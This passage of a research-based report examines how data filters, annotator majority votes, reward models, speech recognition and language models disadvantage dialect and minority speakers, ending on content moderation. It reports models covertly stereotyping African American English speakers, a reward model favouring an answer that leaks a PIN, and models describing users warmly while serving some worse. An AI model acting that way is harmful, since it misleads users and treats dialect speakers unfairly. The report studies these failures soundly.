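Developers still have a reason to keep such filters, which can raise benchmark scores. Pouget and colleagues (2024), whose work *FineVision* (2025) summarises, found that keeping only English image-text pairs made models worse at understanding other cultures and at recognising images from poorer households. The same filter raised scores on benchmarks built around Western images, so a team that used only those benchmarks would have seen an improvement.

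### What open corpora use now

These audits cover open text corpora up to the end of 2024, whose makers rely heavily on learned classifiers as well as rules. Several later corpora include C4, so they inherit the gaps left by its blocklist. Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, so favouring text that resembles Wikipedia does not always disadvantage the dialect.

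The share of African American English also varies widely between corpora. The same imperfect dialect software found it in 0.12% of documents in Dolma, about 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.01% in DCLM. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only the pages that a classifier rates as highly educational, the share was 0.0009% (15,907 of 1.8 billion documents), roughly a thirtieth of FineWeb's. Everyday conversation is rarely educational in the way a school textbook is, so such a filter can remove nearly all of a dialect even if it never mistakes the dialect for abuse.

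More recent work casts doubt on whether the filtering is necessary. For *FineVision*, an open dataset of images and text from October 2025, the developers used a model to score every example on four measures of quality. Training on all the examples gave better average benchmark results than training on only the highest-scoring ones. The developers limit this conclusion to their own scores, and their data came from existing datasets, which are cleaner than a raw crawl.

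For many commercial models, outsiders cannot check whether data cleaning removed text by or about minorities. Stranisci and Hardmeier searched 55 technical reports for filters against harmful content and found no description of one for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 or Grok-2. Google's report on its Gemma models covered the subject in a few general sentences. Those models are now old, but the audits described here were possible only because other developers published their data or filters.

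### The case for filtering, and alternatives to deletion

Some filtering protects the same groups that careless filtering harms. Kreutzer and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the text in one dataset was pornographic in 11 of the languages they checked. A model with little other text to learn from could reproduce it. C4's blocklist lowered the share of texts that African American English speakers judged stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to write, although they still judged about a quarter of the remaining texts stereotyped. Investigators also found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, an image dataset already filtered with CLIP. Such images should be removed regardless of any effect on representation.

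Longpre and colleagues (2024) found that toxicity filtering made models less likely to produce toxic text, but also lowered their scores on general benchmarks and made them worse at recognising toxicity. A model trained on little abusive text has fewer examples to draw on when a moderator uses it to identify abuse. The right amount of filtering therefore depends on what the model is for.

Quality filters can't replace harm filters, because they discard a lot of ordinary writing and keep most of the harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran a quality filter trained on Wikipedia, which removed 15% of sentences but kept about nine in ten of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. A filter based on recommended web pages removed 45% of sentences and still kept 69% of the flagged ones.

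Developers don't have to delete every page that a filter flags. Meta's developers labelled toxic text in the data for Llama 3 without removing it, and used the labels at a later stage. C4 is available with and without the blocklist applied. For the multilingual model BLOOM, researchers held workshops with language communities to list websites worth including, so they could use local knowledge instead of guessing which pages were bad. Dolma's developers tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects before using it. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest publishing a quality score and known faults for each language instead of cutting small collections further, except where almost none of the text is in the right language.

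There is less evidence that these alternatives help than that filters remove text unevenly. Most audits only count lost pages. To learn how the losses affect models, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without a filter and test both on the affected community's own language, which is expensive at full scale. Restoring pages could also bring back material that misrepresents the community. Native speakers recognised African American English in some C4 texts, but judged 51% of those texts unlikely to be by a native speaker. Many of these seemed machine-made, and in others, companies imitated the dialect to sell things.

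## Whose judgement the labels and ratings record

Toxicity classifiers, guardrails and the reward models that score answers during post-training are all trained on examples that people have labelled. A company or research team writes guidelines that define categories such as "hateful" or "harmless". It then recruits annotators, often through a crowdsourcing platform, and shows each item to several of them, typically three to five according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The team usually takes a majority vote and trains on the winning label.

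Annotators have little say over the categories. Ziems and colleagues point out that clients and project managers often choose which values the labels should reflect, although developers treat the results as "human preferences". Annotators also often do not know who wrote the text they are labelling.

A majority vote usually corrects annotators' occasional slips, because they rarely make the same slip on the same item, but it works badly when only a few of them have the knowledge an item requires. If four annotators read "I have thrown away water" literally, they will outvote the one midwife who knows it means a woman is in labour.

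### When most annotators lack the context

An invented example shows how much the make-up of the annotator pool matters. Suppose a post contains a reclaimed slur, a word that members of the group it once insulted now use among themselves without offence. Suppose also that the group makes up 20% of the pool, and that 90% of annotators from the group would judge the post harmless, but only 40% of the others would. An annotator picked at random then answers "harmless" with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, so a majority of five random annotators would judge the post harmless 50% of the time. With five annotators from the group, the majority would do so 99% of the time.

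| In-group share of the pool | One annotator says "harmless" | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 32% | 2% |
| 10% | 45% | 41% | 16% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 65% | 76% | over 99% |
| 100% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |

Hiring more annotators helps only if the in-group is a large enough share of the pool. If its share is a tenth, raising the number of annotators from five to 101 cuts the majority vote's chance of matching the in-group's judgement from 41% to 16%. A developer who saw only the vote totals would probably trust the larger vote more.

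Quality control can make this worse. Some methods estimate annotators' competence from how often they agree with the others, and give less weight to those who often disagree. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that such methods can discard valid labels from minorities.

### African American English labelled as toxic

The best-known evidence of this problem comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which examined two widely used collections of tweets. One had about 25,000 tweets with at least three annotators each, and the other had about 100,000 with five each. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more often annotators had called it offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35).

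Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The first marked as offensive 46.3% of the tweets in African American English that annotators had labelled inoffensive, against 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The second also made the opposite error more often for White-aligned English, passing as harmless 30.5% of the tweets that annotators had marked as spam, abusive or hateful, against 4.2% for African American English. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found systematic racial bias with all five collections they tested.

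The dialect software behind these figures makes many mistakes, so Sap and colleagues also ran the first classifier on tweets by people who had stated their race. It rated 20.0% of tweets by African American authors as offensive, compared with 13.5% of those by white authors. Besides the annotators, the way the tweets were collected may be a cause. The team that built the first collection had searched for tweets containing terms from the Hatebase list of slurs, and only a sixth of the results were inoffensive. A classifier trained on such a sample could learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse.

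An experiment with new annotators tested whether the instructions affected their labels. Annotators who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% among those who also saw the likely dialect, and to 30.1% among those whose instructions encouraged them to consider the author's likely race. The experiment shows that a line of context changes labels. But about 75% of the annotators were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so it cannot show which labels speakers of the dialect would consider right.

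### Reclaimed slurs

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much judgements of harm depend on who wrote a post. They took 109 tweets in which non-binary people used a slur without apparent malice, and made several versions of each by swapping in other slurs. Two annotators from a group of six, all transgender or non-binary, judged each version. The annotators considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur refers to, and 82.4% if the author did not. A single label based on the text alone would therefore often be wrong for one of these two kinds of author.

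The guidelines explain part of this gap, because they defined a pejorative slur or a negative stereotype as harmful only when an outsider wrote it. But Dorn and colleagues gave the language models they tested the same definition, and the models still treated most in-group authors as outsiders. When GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, flagged a post without information about who wrote it, the annotators agreed only 18% of the time if they assumed an in-group author.

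In-group annotators also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 people who were Black, LGBTQIA+ or women each judged 100 posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa, never exceeded 0.33 on any question. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether a moderation system should report the post if the author was in-group. When one post mentioned wanting "a lemonade moment", one annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released the album *Lemonade*, while another thought the post was nonsense.

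Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed far more often than Chance and colleagues' annotators, with a kappa of 0.80 for in-group authors. Dorn's annotators followed a long definition of harm, whereas Chance's received no training and gave their personal judgements. The two studies also used different posts, but detailed guidelines can produce agreement by settling the disputed question in advance.

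Although Chance and colleagues' annotators disagreed with one another, they judged posts differently depending on who wrote them, which Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, could not do. For the slur against Black people, the average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 if the author was not Black and 0.42 if the author was. This is consistent with Perspective's training on comments that crowdworkers labelled without information about who wrote them.

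### Safety ratings by group

Developers also pay people to judge whether a chatbot's answers are safe. For one part of the DICES dataset, Aroyo and colleagues had 104 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. In one, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully encourages them. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters considered this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. At those rates, a panel of five Black raters would call it unsafe by majority vote more than 80% of the time, and a panel of five white raters would do so about 25% of the time.

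Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and raters rarely split so clearly by race. They analysed about 101,000 ratings of 1,340 conversations with a statistical model that accounted for some raters being stricter and some conversations more provocative. Race or ethnicity alone had no clear effect, except in a mixed group of seven people. Combinations of race and gender mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were less likely.

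The raters' majority verdict also differed from that of the company's own safety specialists on 34% of the 350 conversations. In nearly all of these, the specialists considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. The majority may be right, but a "safe" label based on its verdict can hide objections from almost half the raters.

### From ratings to reward models

To train a reward model, developers show annotators two answers to a prompt and ask which is better. The reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If 80% of annotators prefer A, its score ends up about 1.4 points higher than B's. The gap is the same whether the other 20% were careless or all spoke the same dialect. Post-training then makes answers like A more likely for everyone.

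Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English, then checked whether each model still scored the better answer higher. All 17 became less accurate, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. When "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one model went from ranking a refusal higher to ranking an answer that gave out a PIN higher.

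The converted text may account for some of the drop. In an earlier check of the conversion method, students who spoke the dialect rated such text 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but 3.01 for sounding natural. Mire and colleagues also had the reward models score 2,365 human-written texts in African American English, along with mainstream versions. Nine models scored the African American English texts significantly higher, six scored the mainstream versions significantly higher and two showed no significant difference. All 17 had scored mainstream English higher in the test with converted texts. However, the human-written texts came without prompts, which reward models normally need, so this comparison is also imperfect.

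In a follow-up, *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested ten other reward models and found no consistent penalty for African American English. Yang gave each model the same reasoning problems in African American English and standard English, followed by the same correct answers. Eight gave significantly different scores to the two versions, but on average they favoured standard English for algorithm problems and African American English for logic and planning. The differences were small. Yang did not repeat the test of whether the models could pick the better answer, so the follow-up does not contradict Mire and colleagues' main result.

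Neither study shows that annotators caused these differences. Mire and colleagues found that African American English is scarce in preference data, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy. But developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, which may already have learned from web text to treat the dialect differently.

It is also unclear what speakers of African American English want from a reward model. All 17 models that Mire and colleagues tested scored mainstream answers higher than answers in the dialect, even when the prompt was in the dialect. That looks like bias, but they also cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used the dialect than when it used standard English.

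### Ratings from several countries

Some newer datasets include raters from more than one country. The larger part of DICES has 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people from India and the United States. All the conversations are in English, which excludes Indians who don't read it. For PRISM, a 2024 preference dataset, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and linked each person's ratings to information about that person. That averages 20 people per country, too few to estimate a typical national opinion precisely, let alone the views of a minority within the country.

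Mire and colleagues note that such work challenges the assumption that dominant communities' preferences hold elsewhere. But they add that it has concentrated on geography, leaving dialects and other social differences within countries understudied.

### Keeping the disagreement

Recruiters can select annotators for the knowledge a task requires. *Confusing the Map for the Territory*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that annotators should at least have lived experience of the culture in question, and that random anonymous workers from the right country are not enough. Platforms have censored the Arabic word *shaheed* (martyr) as harmful, although people also use it for someone who died of an illness. An annotator who has heard the word at an ordinary funeral is less likely to mislabel that use as harmful.

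The team also needs to record who rated each item, or nobody can check whether one group was outvoted. Developers publish little about the annotators behind most preference datasets. But detailed records carry a privacy risk, especially for small groups. Homan and colleagues put four Middle Eastern or North African raters into an "Other" category to protect their anonymity, which also removed their group from the results.

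*Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) explains that keeping the whole distribution of answers, instead of only the winning label, preserves minority opinions. In the invented example, a classifier would learn to predict 0.5 instead of an effectively random "harmless" or "harmful" label. But 0.5 could also mean that every group was evenly split. To show that in-group annotators mostly agreed, the team has to store 0.9 for them and 0.4 for the rest.

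A model can also learn each annotator's or group's answers separately. Aroyo and colleagues describe a 2022 design that shares most of a neural network across annotators but models each one individually. A moderator could then look at the predictions for people who know the context. *NUTMEG* uses information about groups to separate consistent differences between them from mistakes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which covers several low-resource languages, clusters annotators by how often they agree, so it needs only anonymous ID numbers. But it may be unclear which community, if any, a cluster represents.

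A project designed to record disagreement still has to remove careless work. For DICES, reviewers looked for raters who answered too fast, gave the same answer repeatedly or disagreed with others unusually often, then inspected their answers by hand before excluding anyone. The last criterion could have removed the people whose views the project was meant to capture, but there is little sign that it did. In the American part, the reviewers excluded 6 of 29 Black raters, 5 of 30 white raters, 5 of 26 Asian raters and none of the 22 Latino raters.

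Annotators can also discuss difficult items. Unlike a vote, a discussion lets one of them explain, for example, that a post quotes a song. Communications of the ACM recommends workshops for these discussions but does not test whether they improve the labels. Confident participants might talk others out of a sound objection, so it would be sensible to collect individual answers first.

How much disagreement to keep depends on the question. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement that comes from error, which a team should resolve, from disagreement that reflects people's backgrounds and beliefs, which it should preserve. For example, a fluent speaker can settle what the Malawian expression means, but there may be no single answer to whether a joke about a group is acceptable.

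### The limits of sorting annotators by group

Demographics predict only part of how people label. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited share of the variation. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that group differences depend on the task and that adding demographic information to a model may help little. It also cites a study in which individual annotators contradicted their own answers about 25% of the time.

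These averages can hide large differences on a few items, though. If Black and white annotators agree on 95 posts and disagree on five about lynching, race will explain little of the total variation, but the choice of annotators will matter most for those five posts.

Small groups give noisy estimates. The gap between Black and white raters on the lynching conversation was 34 percentage points, but with so few people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 60 points. DICES had only ten Indigenous raters across all its parts, including people as different as Native Hawaiians and Indigenous Mexicans. If half of the ten objected to something, the margin of error would be about 30 points either way.

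Finally, no annotator speaks for a whole community. The assumption in the invented example that 90% of in-group annotators agree is optimistic, given how little Chance and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another. If only 60% agreed, a majority of five annotators would match the community's majority view just 68% of the time. Chance and colleagues recruited through networks for Black, queer and women AI researchers, and they don't claim that their annotators represent anyone else.

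## How models misread dialect, idiom and local speech

A model trained on incomplete data and mislabelled examples can fail a speaker in three ways. Speech recognition may produce the wrong words. A language model may receive the right words but interpret them literally, or in the sense most other people would intend. Or it may interpret the message correctly and still rate the speaker as less intelligent because of their dialect.

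| Failure | Words used | Intended meaning | Meaning assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | "She be comin' late on Fridays" | She usually comes late on Fridays | "She became late on Fridays" |
| Meaning | An Iranian taxi driver: "Be my guest this time" | A courtesy, after which the passenger should insist on paying | The ride is free |
| Judgement | "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" | Waking from a bad dream is always a relief | The same, but the speaker seems less intelligent |

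### When speech recognition gets the words wrong

In African American English, "be" before a verb can mark a habit. Mojarad and Tang (2026) note in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* that speech recognition software may turn "be comin'" into "became". This error can replace a habit with a single change in the past.

Researchers usually measure such mistakes with the word error rate, (S + D + I) / N. S, D and I are the numbers of words the software substitutes, deletes and inserts compared with a person's transcript, and N is the number of words in the person's transcript. In the example, "became" replaces "be" and "comin'" disappears, so there are two errors in six words, or 33%. The transcript "She be comin' late Friday" would also score 33%, although it loses less of the meaning.

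*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. It was highest for Black men, at 41%. The systems got more than half the words wrong in 23% of the recordings of Black speakers and 1.6% of those of white speakers.

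To test whether the systems struggled with vocabulary and grammar or with pronunciation, Koenecke and colleagues compared error rates on 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words. The rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers, so pronunciation and rhythm must account for much of the gap. Region could also contribute, since the white speakers were all from California and the Black speakers were from the eastern United States. But errors rose with the number of African American English features in a recording, and in Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few of these features, the error rate was close to that of the white speakers.

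Speech recognition errors also vary with grammar. Mojarad and Tang tested five freely available systems on 10,036 stretches of speech by 223 African Americans. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "they walking too fast", was associated with an error rate 10 to 14 percentage points higher. When speakers dropped the last consonant of a word such as "test", the systems often got that word wrong, but there was little effect on the rest. Commercial systems make the same kind of mistake. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) lists cases where "next" was transcribed as "neck".

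These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the grammatical features are much rarer than the pronunciation features. Recordings that a linguist coded for Koenecke and colleagues had an average of 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical ones. A missing "are" can therefore cause more errors where it occurs and still contribute less to the overall gap. Some of those errors may also be harmless. If the software adds "are" to "they walking too fast", the error rate is 25%, but the meaning is unchanged.

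### Whether newer speech systems have closed the gap

Mojarad and Tang's systems were small, and some of their recordings date from the 1960s, so their overall error rates of 28% to 56% are a poor guide to commercial products. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, looked for a trend across 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025. They used eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each set, they compared a standard accent, usually mainstream American, with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap in error rates ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets.

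Choosing the worst accent in each set makes the gaps look large, and with only 16 systems the test could miss a moderate improvement. There is stronger evidence that some newer systems do worse. On one set, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with a 2023 Meta system than with an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper. Meta had built its system to cover more than 1,000 languages but had not tested it on any dataset designed to represent different accents. Across all the developers' reports, only 12 of 61 evaluations considered accents, while mainstream American English was always included. A developer may therefore release a new system without knowing that it does worse on Ugandan speech, though it would probably notice a decline on American speech.

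The newest figures come from *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), which tested two voice models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, on spoken questions. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Indian English | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Spanish-accented | 10.4% | 8.8% |
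| Mandarin-accented | 11.9% | 10.2% |

Both models gave mostly correct answers for every accent, but they were wrong nearly twice as often for Mandarin-accented speakers as for General American ones. These error rates aren't comparable with the older ones, which measured errors in words, because a model can mishear a word and still answer correctly. The four accents did not include African American English.

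The human transcripts that researchers treat as correct can also be wrong. *Beyond WER* (2026) found that professional annotators who didn't know a speaker's culture misheard the names of local foods and bands. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to what the speakers meant, so the researchers used its transcripts as the reference and had a person check 750 of them. This probably improved the reference, but any mistake the tested system shares with Gemini counts as correct.

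Recognition errors can also lower people's opinion of a speaker, even when no AI model judges anyone. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) tested seven captioning services on four videos of people with non-standard American accents. Average error rates ranged from 17% for Adobe to 31% for Google Meet. In an experiment with 207 people in the United States, subtitle errors lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the content.

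*I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that speech recognition errors left African American users feeling "othered". Mojarad and Tang add that these users change how they speak so that the software will recognise them. If developers train on recordings from their own products, the data may contain less African American English than these users speak at home, though nobody appears to have measured this effect.

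### When the words are right but the meaning is wrong

Even with a perfect transcript, a model can take a phrase too literally, as with the Malawian message about thrown-away water. Idiom tests usually measure whether a model can identify what a phrase means, and recent models do well on them in widely used languages. Politeness is harder to test, because a model can interpret every word correctly and still give the wrong reply.

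*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) examines *taarof*, an Iranian custom of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to refuse, and refuse offers they intend to accept. For example, when a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying rather than thank him and get out.

The researchers wrote 450 role-play scenarios and had native Persian speakers review them. In 70% of the scenarios, Iranian custom calls for taarof. In the rest, taarof would be out of place. For example, when an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting, the boss would seem rude to decline it. The researchers then used GPT-4 to check whether each reply matched the expected behaviour, and its ratings agreed with human judgement in 94% of a sample of 50.

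| Who replied | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. A model that always accepted offers and spoke directly would do well in the last column without knowing anything about taarof, so the models' high scores there are weak evidence that they understand it. Each human group had only 11 people, but the gap between native speakers and the models is too wide for the small samples to explain. Native speakers didn't always give the expected reply, so a perfect score isn't a sensible target.

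Ordinary measures of politeness can miss replies that are polite but culturally wrong. A classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from Meta's Llama 3 as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% were right for the situation. For example, accepting a free ride with warm thanks is polite by the standards of most English text, even when it is the wrong response to the offer.

Translating the scenarios into Persian raised the scores of all five models. DeepSeek V3 went from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. The larger models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof from Persian text, but in English they scored almost the same with or without the words "in Iran". An Iranian who writes to a chatbot in English, perhaps because she lives abroad, may therefore get worse advice about her own customs than one who writes in Persian.

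Newer models have replaced all five and may well do better, given the progress on idioms. The test also covers only one custom, so it doesn't measure how models handle proverbs or code-mixing (switching between languages within a message), which depend on different knowledge.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which native speakers of ten English dialects wrote informal prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models sometimes failed to understand the dialects, which made their answers worse.

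### When the dialect changes the verdict on the speaker

Linguists have long studied prejudice against dialects with the *matched guise* technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects or languages and describe the speakers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique for language models and called it *matched guise probing*. They gave a model a text in African American English, such as a tweet about bad dreams, and asked what its writer was like. They then did the same with a standard English version, which began "I am so happy". Neither prompt mentioned race.

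Suppose a model gives "lazy" a 2% probability of being the next word after the African American English version of a text and 1% after the standard English version. The natural logarithm of the ratio, log(0.02/0.01), is about 0.69. The average of this figure over many texts measures how strongly the model associates the word with the dialect. A positive average means the model associates the word more with African American English than with standard English, and zero means no difference.

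Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives that older models associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Overall, the associations were more negative than those American students had reported about African Americans in a series of surveys since 1933. But when the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, so direct questions about race would not have revealed the prejudice.

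The two versions of a text can differ in more than dialect. The standard version of the dream tweet also changes "cus" to "because", so a model might be reacting to informal spelling. To check this, the researchers tested individual grammatical features, texts with added noise, and other dialects such as Appalachian English. Every feature of African American English they tested evoked the stereotypes, and a general bias against non-standard text could not explain the results.

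### What studies from 2026 add

Kondapally and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,019 pairs of tweets and three later models: Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3 and a small OpenAI model. The models scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When they scored the tweets separately, they rated the standard versions more favourably on nearly every trait, though often by a small margin.

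The researchers expressed each gap as Cohen's d, the average difference between the two versions' scores divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For articulateness, d was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models. If the differences followed a normal distribution, a d of 0.6 would mean the standard version scored higher in about 73% of pairs. The true share is probably lower, because two scores on a 1-to-5 scale are often equal.

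Putting the two tweets in the same prompt generally widened the gap. DeepSeek V3's values of d rose by 52% on average. An increase of that size would raise a d of 0.6 to about 0.9, and the share of pairs in which the standard version won from 73% to about 82%. Naming the dialects in these paired prompts widened the gap further for DeepSeek and the OpenAI model. But in other versions of Llama, pairing the tweets did not consistently widen the gap when the prompt left the dialects unnamed.

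The increase may occur because the two tweets say the same thing, so there is little besides dialect to tell them apart. Dialect might count for less in real job applications, which differ in many other ways. But an employer who uses a model to rank candidates is also comparing them with each other, so a test that scores each text separately could understate the problem.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how models respond to a user's dialect and to a stated race or nationality. They asked Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others stated no identity but gave the instruction in African American English, Singlish (the local English of Singapore) or standard English. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail to complete the sentence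 when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white, while Qwen never refused.

Introductions that stated the user's identity seem to have confused Gemma, more so when they included the word "Black". Haq and Saldías conclude instead that dialect gets past the model's safety filters, but only 38 of the 1,743 failures they counted were outright refusals. In the others, Gemma mostly evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. It did this 630 times when the user stated he was Black and 848 times in total for the other two stated identities, compared with 116 times for African American English and 95 times for plain standard English. The dialect therefore had no advantage over standard English with no stated identity.

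Answers to the dialect prompts were also slightly more negative in tone. The study tested two models with a single artificial instruction for each dialect. The one for African American English began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The results therefore show how the models react to those instructions rather than to the way people write.

Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) was the broader of the two, and had 19 models label matched texts in both dialects for qualities such as toxicity and anger. Developers increasingly use models in place of human annotators. If a model labels African American English as angrier than the same message in standard English, a classifier trained on those labels can learn the same error.

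Asking a model for its opinion of a user is an unreliable test of how it perceives that user. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three small models write messages in the voice of different users, such as a friendly or a lazy one. When they asked the models for their impression of "me", the answers were mostly positive and matched the intended traits about half the time, no better than chance. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity identified whether a message came from a warm or a cold user with 80% to 90% accuracy. The impressions detected this way also helped to predict the quality of the models' replies, so a chatbot may describe a user kindly and still give her worse replies.

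### From test scores to hiring decisions

Hofmann and colleagues also asked models to match each text's writer with an occupation. Models linked African American English less with jobs in general, and least with those that need a degree, such as professor or psychologist. They linked it most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and with music and comedy. In a hypothetical murder trial, the models chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect.

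These experiments show that dialect alone can change a model's output when the model has little other information. They don't show how often employers' software rejects people because of their dialect. A recruiter has a work history, qualifications and perhaps an interview, any of which could outweigh the wording of one message. Many applicants also switch to standard English in a formal letter. Kondapally and colleagues warn that their trait scores don't translate directly into decisions, which may involve human oversight.

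The risk is greater when the system receives informal language. Hofmann and colleagues note that some companies automatically analyse applicants' social media posts. Recorded interviews are another source of informal language, since people use more of their dialect in speech. Software could mistranscribe an answer, and a model could then mark down the faulty transcript. A human reviewer who reads only that transcript might not catch the error, given how subtitle errors affected viewers.

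Researchers could measure the effect on hiring by submitting the same applications in both dialects to a working recruitment system and comparing which versions reach the shortlist. They would also need to track recruiters' final decisions, because a recruiter might correct the model's ranking or accept it.

### Missing data, labels or post-training

In speech recognition, the most likely cause is missing data. The gap on identical phrases suggests that pronunciation is the problem, and Koenecke and colleagues conclude that developers had probably trained on too little audio from Black speakers. But adding more speech of every kind doesn't solve the problem. The smallest system that Mojarad and Tang tested, a version of Whisper trained on 680,000 hours of audio, made the fewest errors overall. Its error rate was still 12 points higher when speakers left out "is" or "are", about the same gap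 as for systems trained on far less audio. Mojarad and Tang also cite work on Irish in which training data balanced between dialects still gave unequal results.

The models handled taarof better in Persian, so missing data can't be the whole explanation for their errors. They had learned the custom but didn't apply it in English, where direct replies are more common. Post-training may have strengthened this tendency by rewarding replies that English-speaking annotators found polite, but the study did not compare models before and after that stage.

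The stereotypes, by contrast, can come from pretraining alone, because the text contains people's prejudices. GPT-2 and the other older models that Hofmann and colleagues tested had no training on human ratings, yet they associated the dialect with the same insults. Training on human ratings made models more positive about African Americans when the group was named explicitly, but left the associations with the dialect in place. Deas and McKeown's results fit this pattern, since models without post-training didn't necessarily lean towards flattering the user. Biased labels and reward models may add to the problem.

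More text in African American English could therefore help a model understand the dialect without making it fairer to the people who speak it. The source of the text matters as much as the amount, since more of the stereotyped writing that remains in C4 would only teach a model more stereotypes.

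## Content moderation errors across languages and cultures

Social media companies use software and human reviewers to decide which posts to remove, hide or leave alone. When the software or reviewers lack context, they remove harmless speech and leave threats and abuse online.

A Tamil journalist in India told the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit in Washington, that she had reported posts threatening in Tamil to kill her, and the platforms found no violation. When she posted a screenshot of abuse she had received, the platform removed it (*Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, Bhatia and Elswah, 2025). A person or program had missed or ignored the threats, and had treated her evidence of abuse as an attack.

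### Two error rates and one threshold

Like the toxicity classifiers that clean training data, moderation software typically scores each post, and the platform acts on posts that score above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the platform removes, FP / (FP + TN), where FP is the number of harmless posts removed and TN the number left up. The false negative rate is the share of rule-breaking posts that stay up, FN / (FN + TP), where FN is the number of rule-breaking posts left up and TP the number removed.

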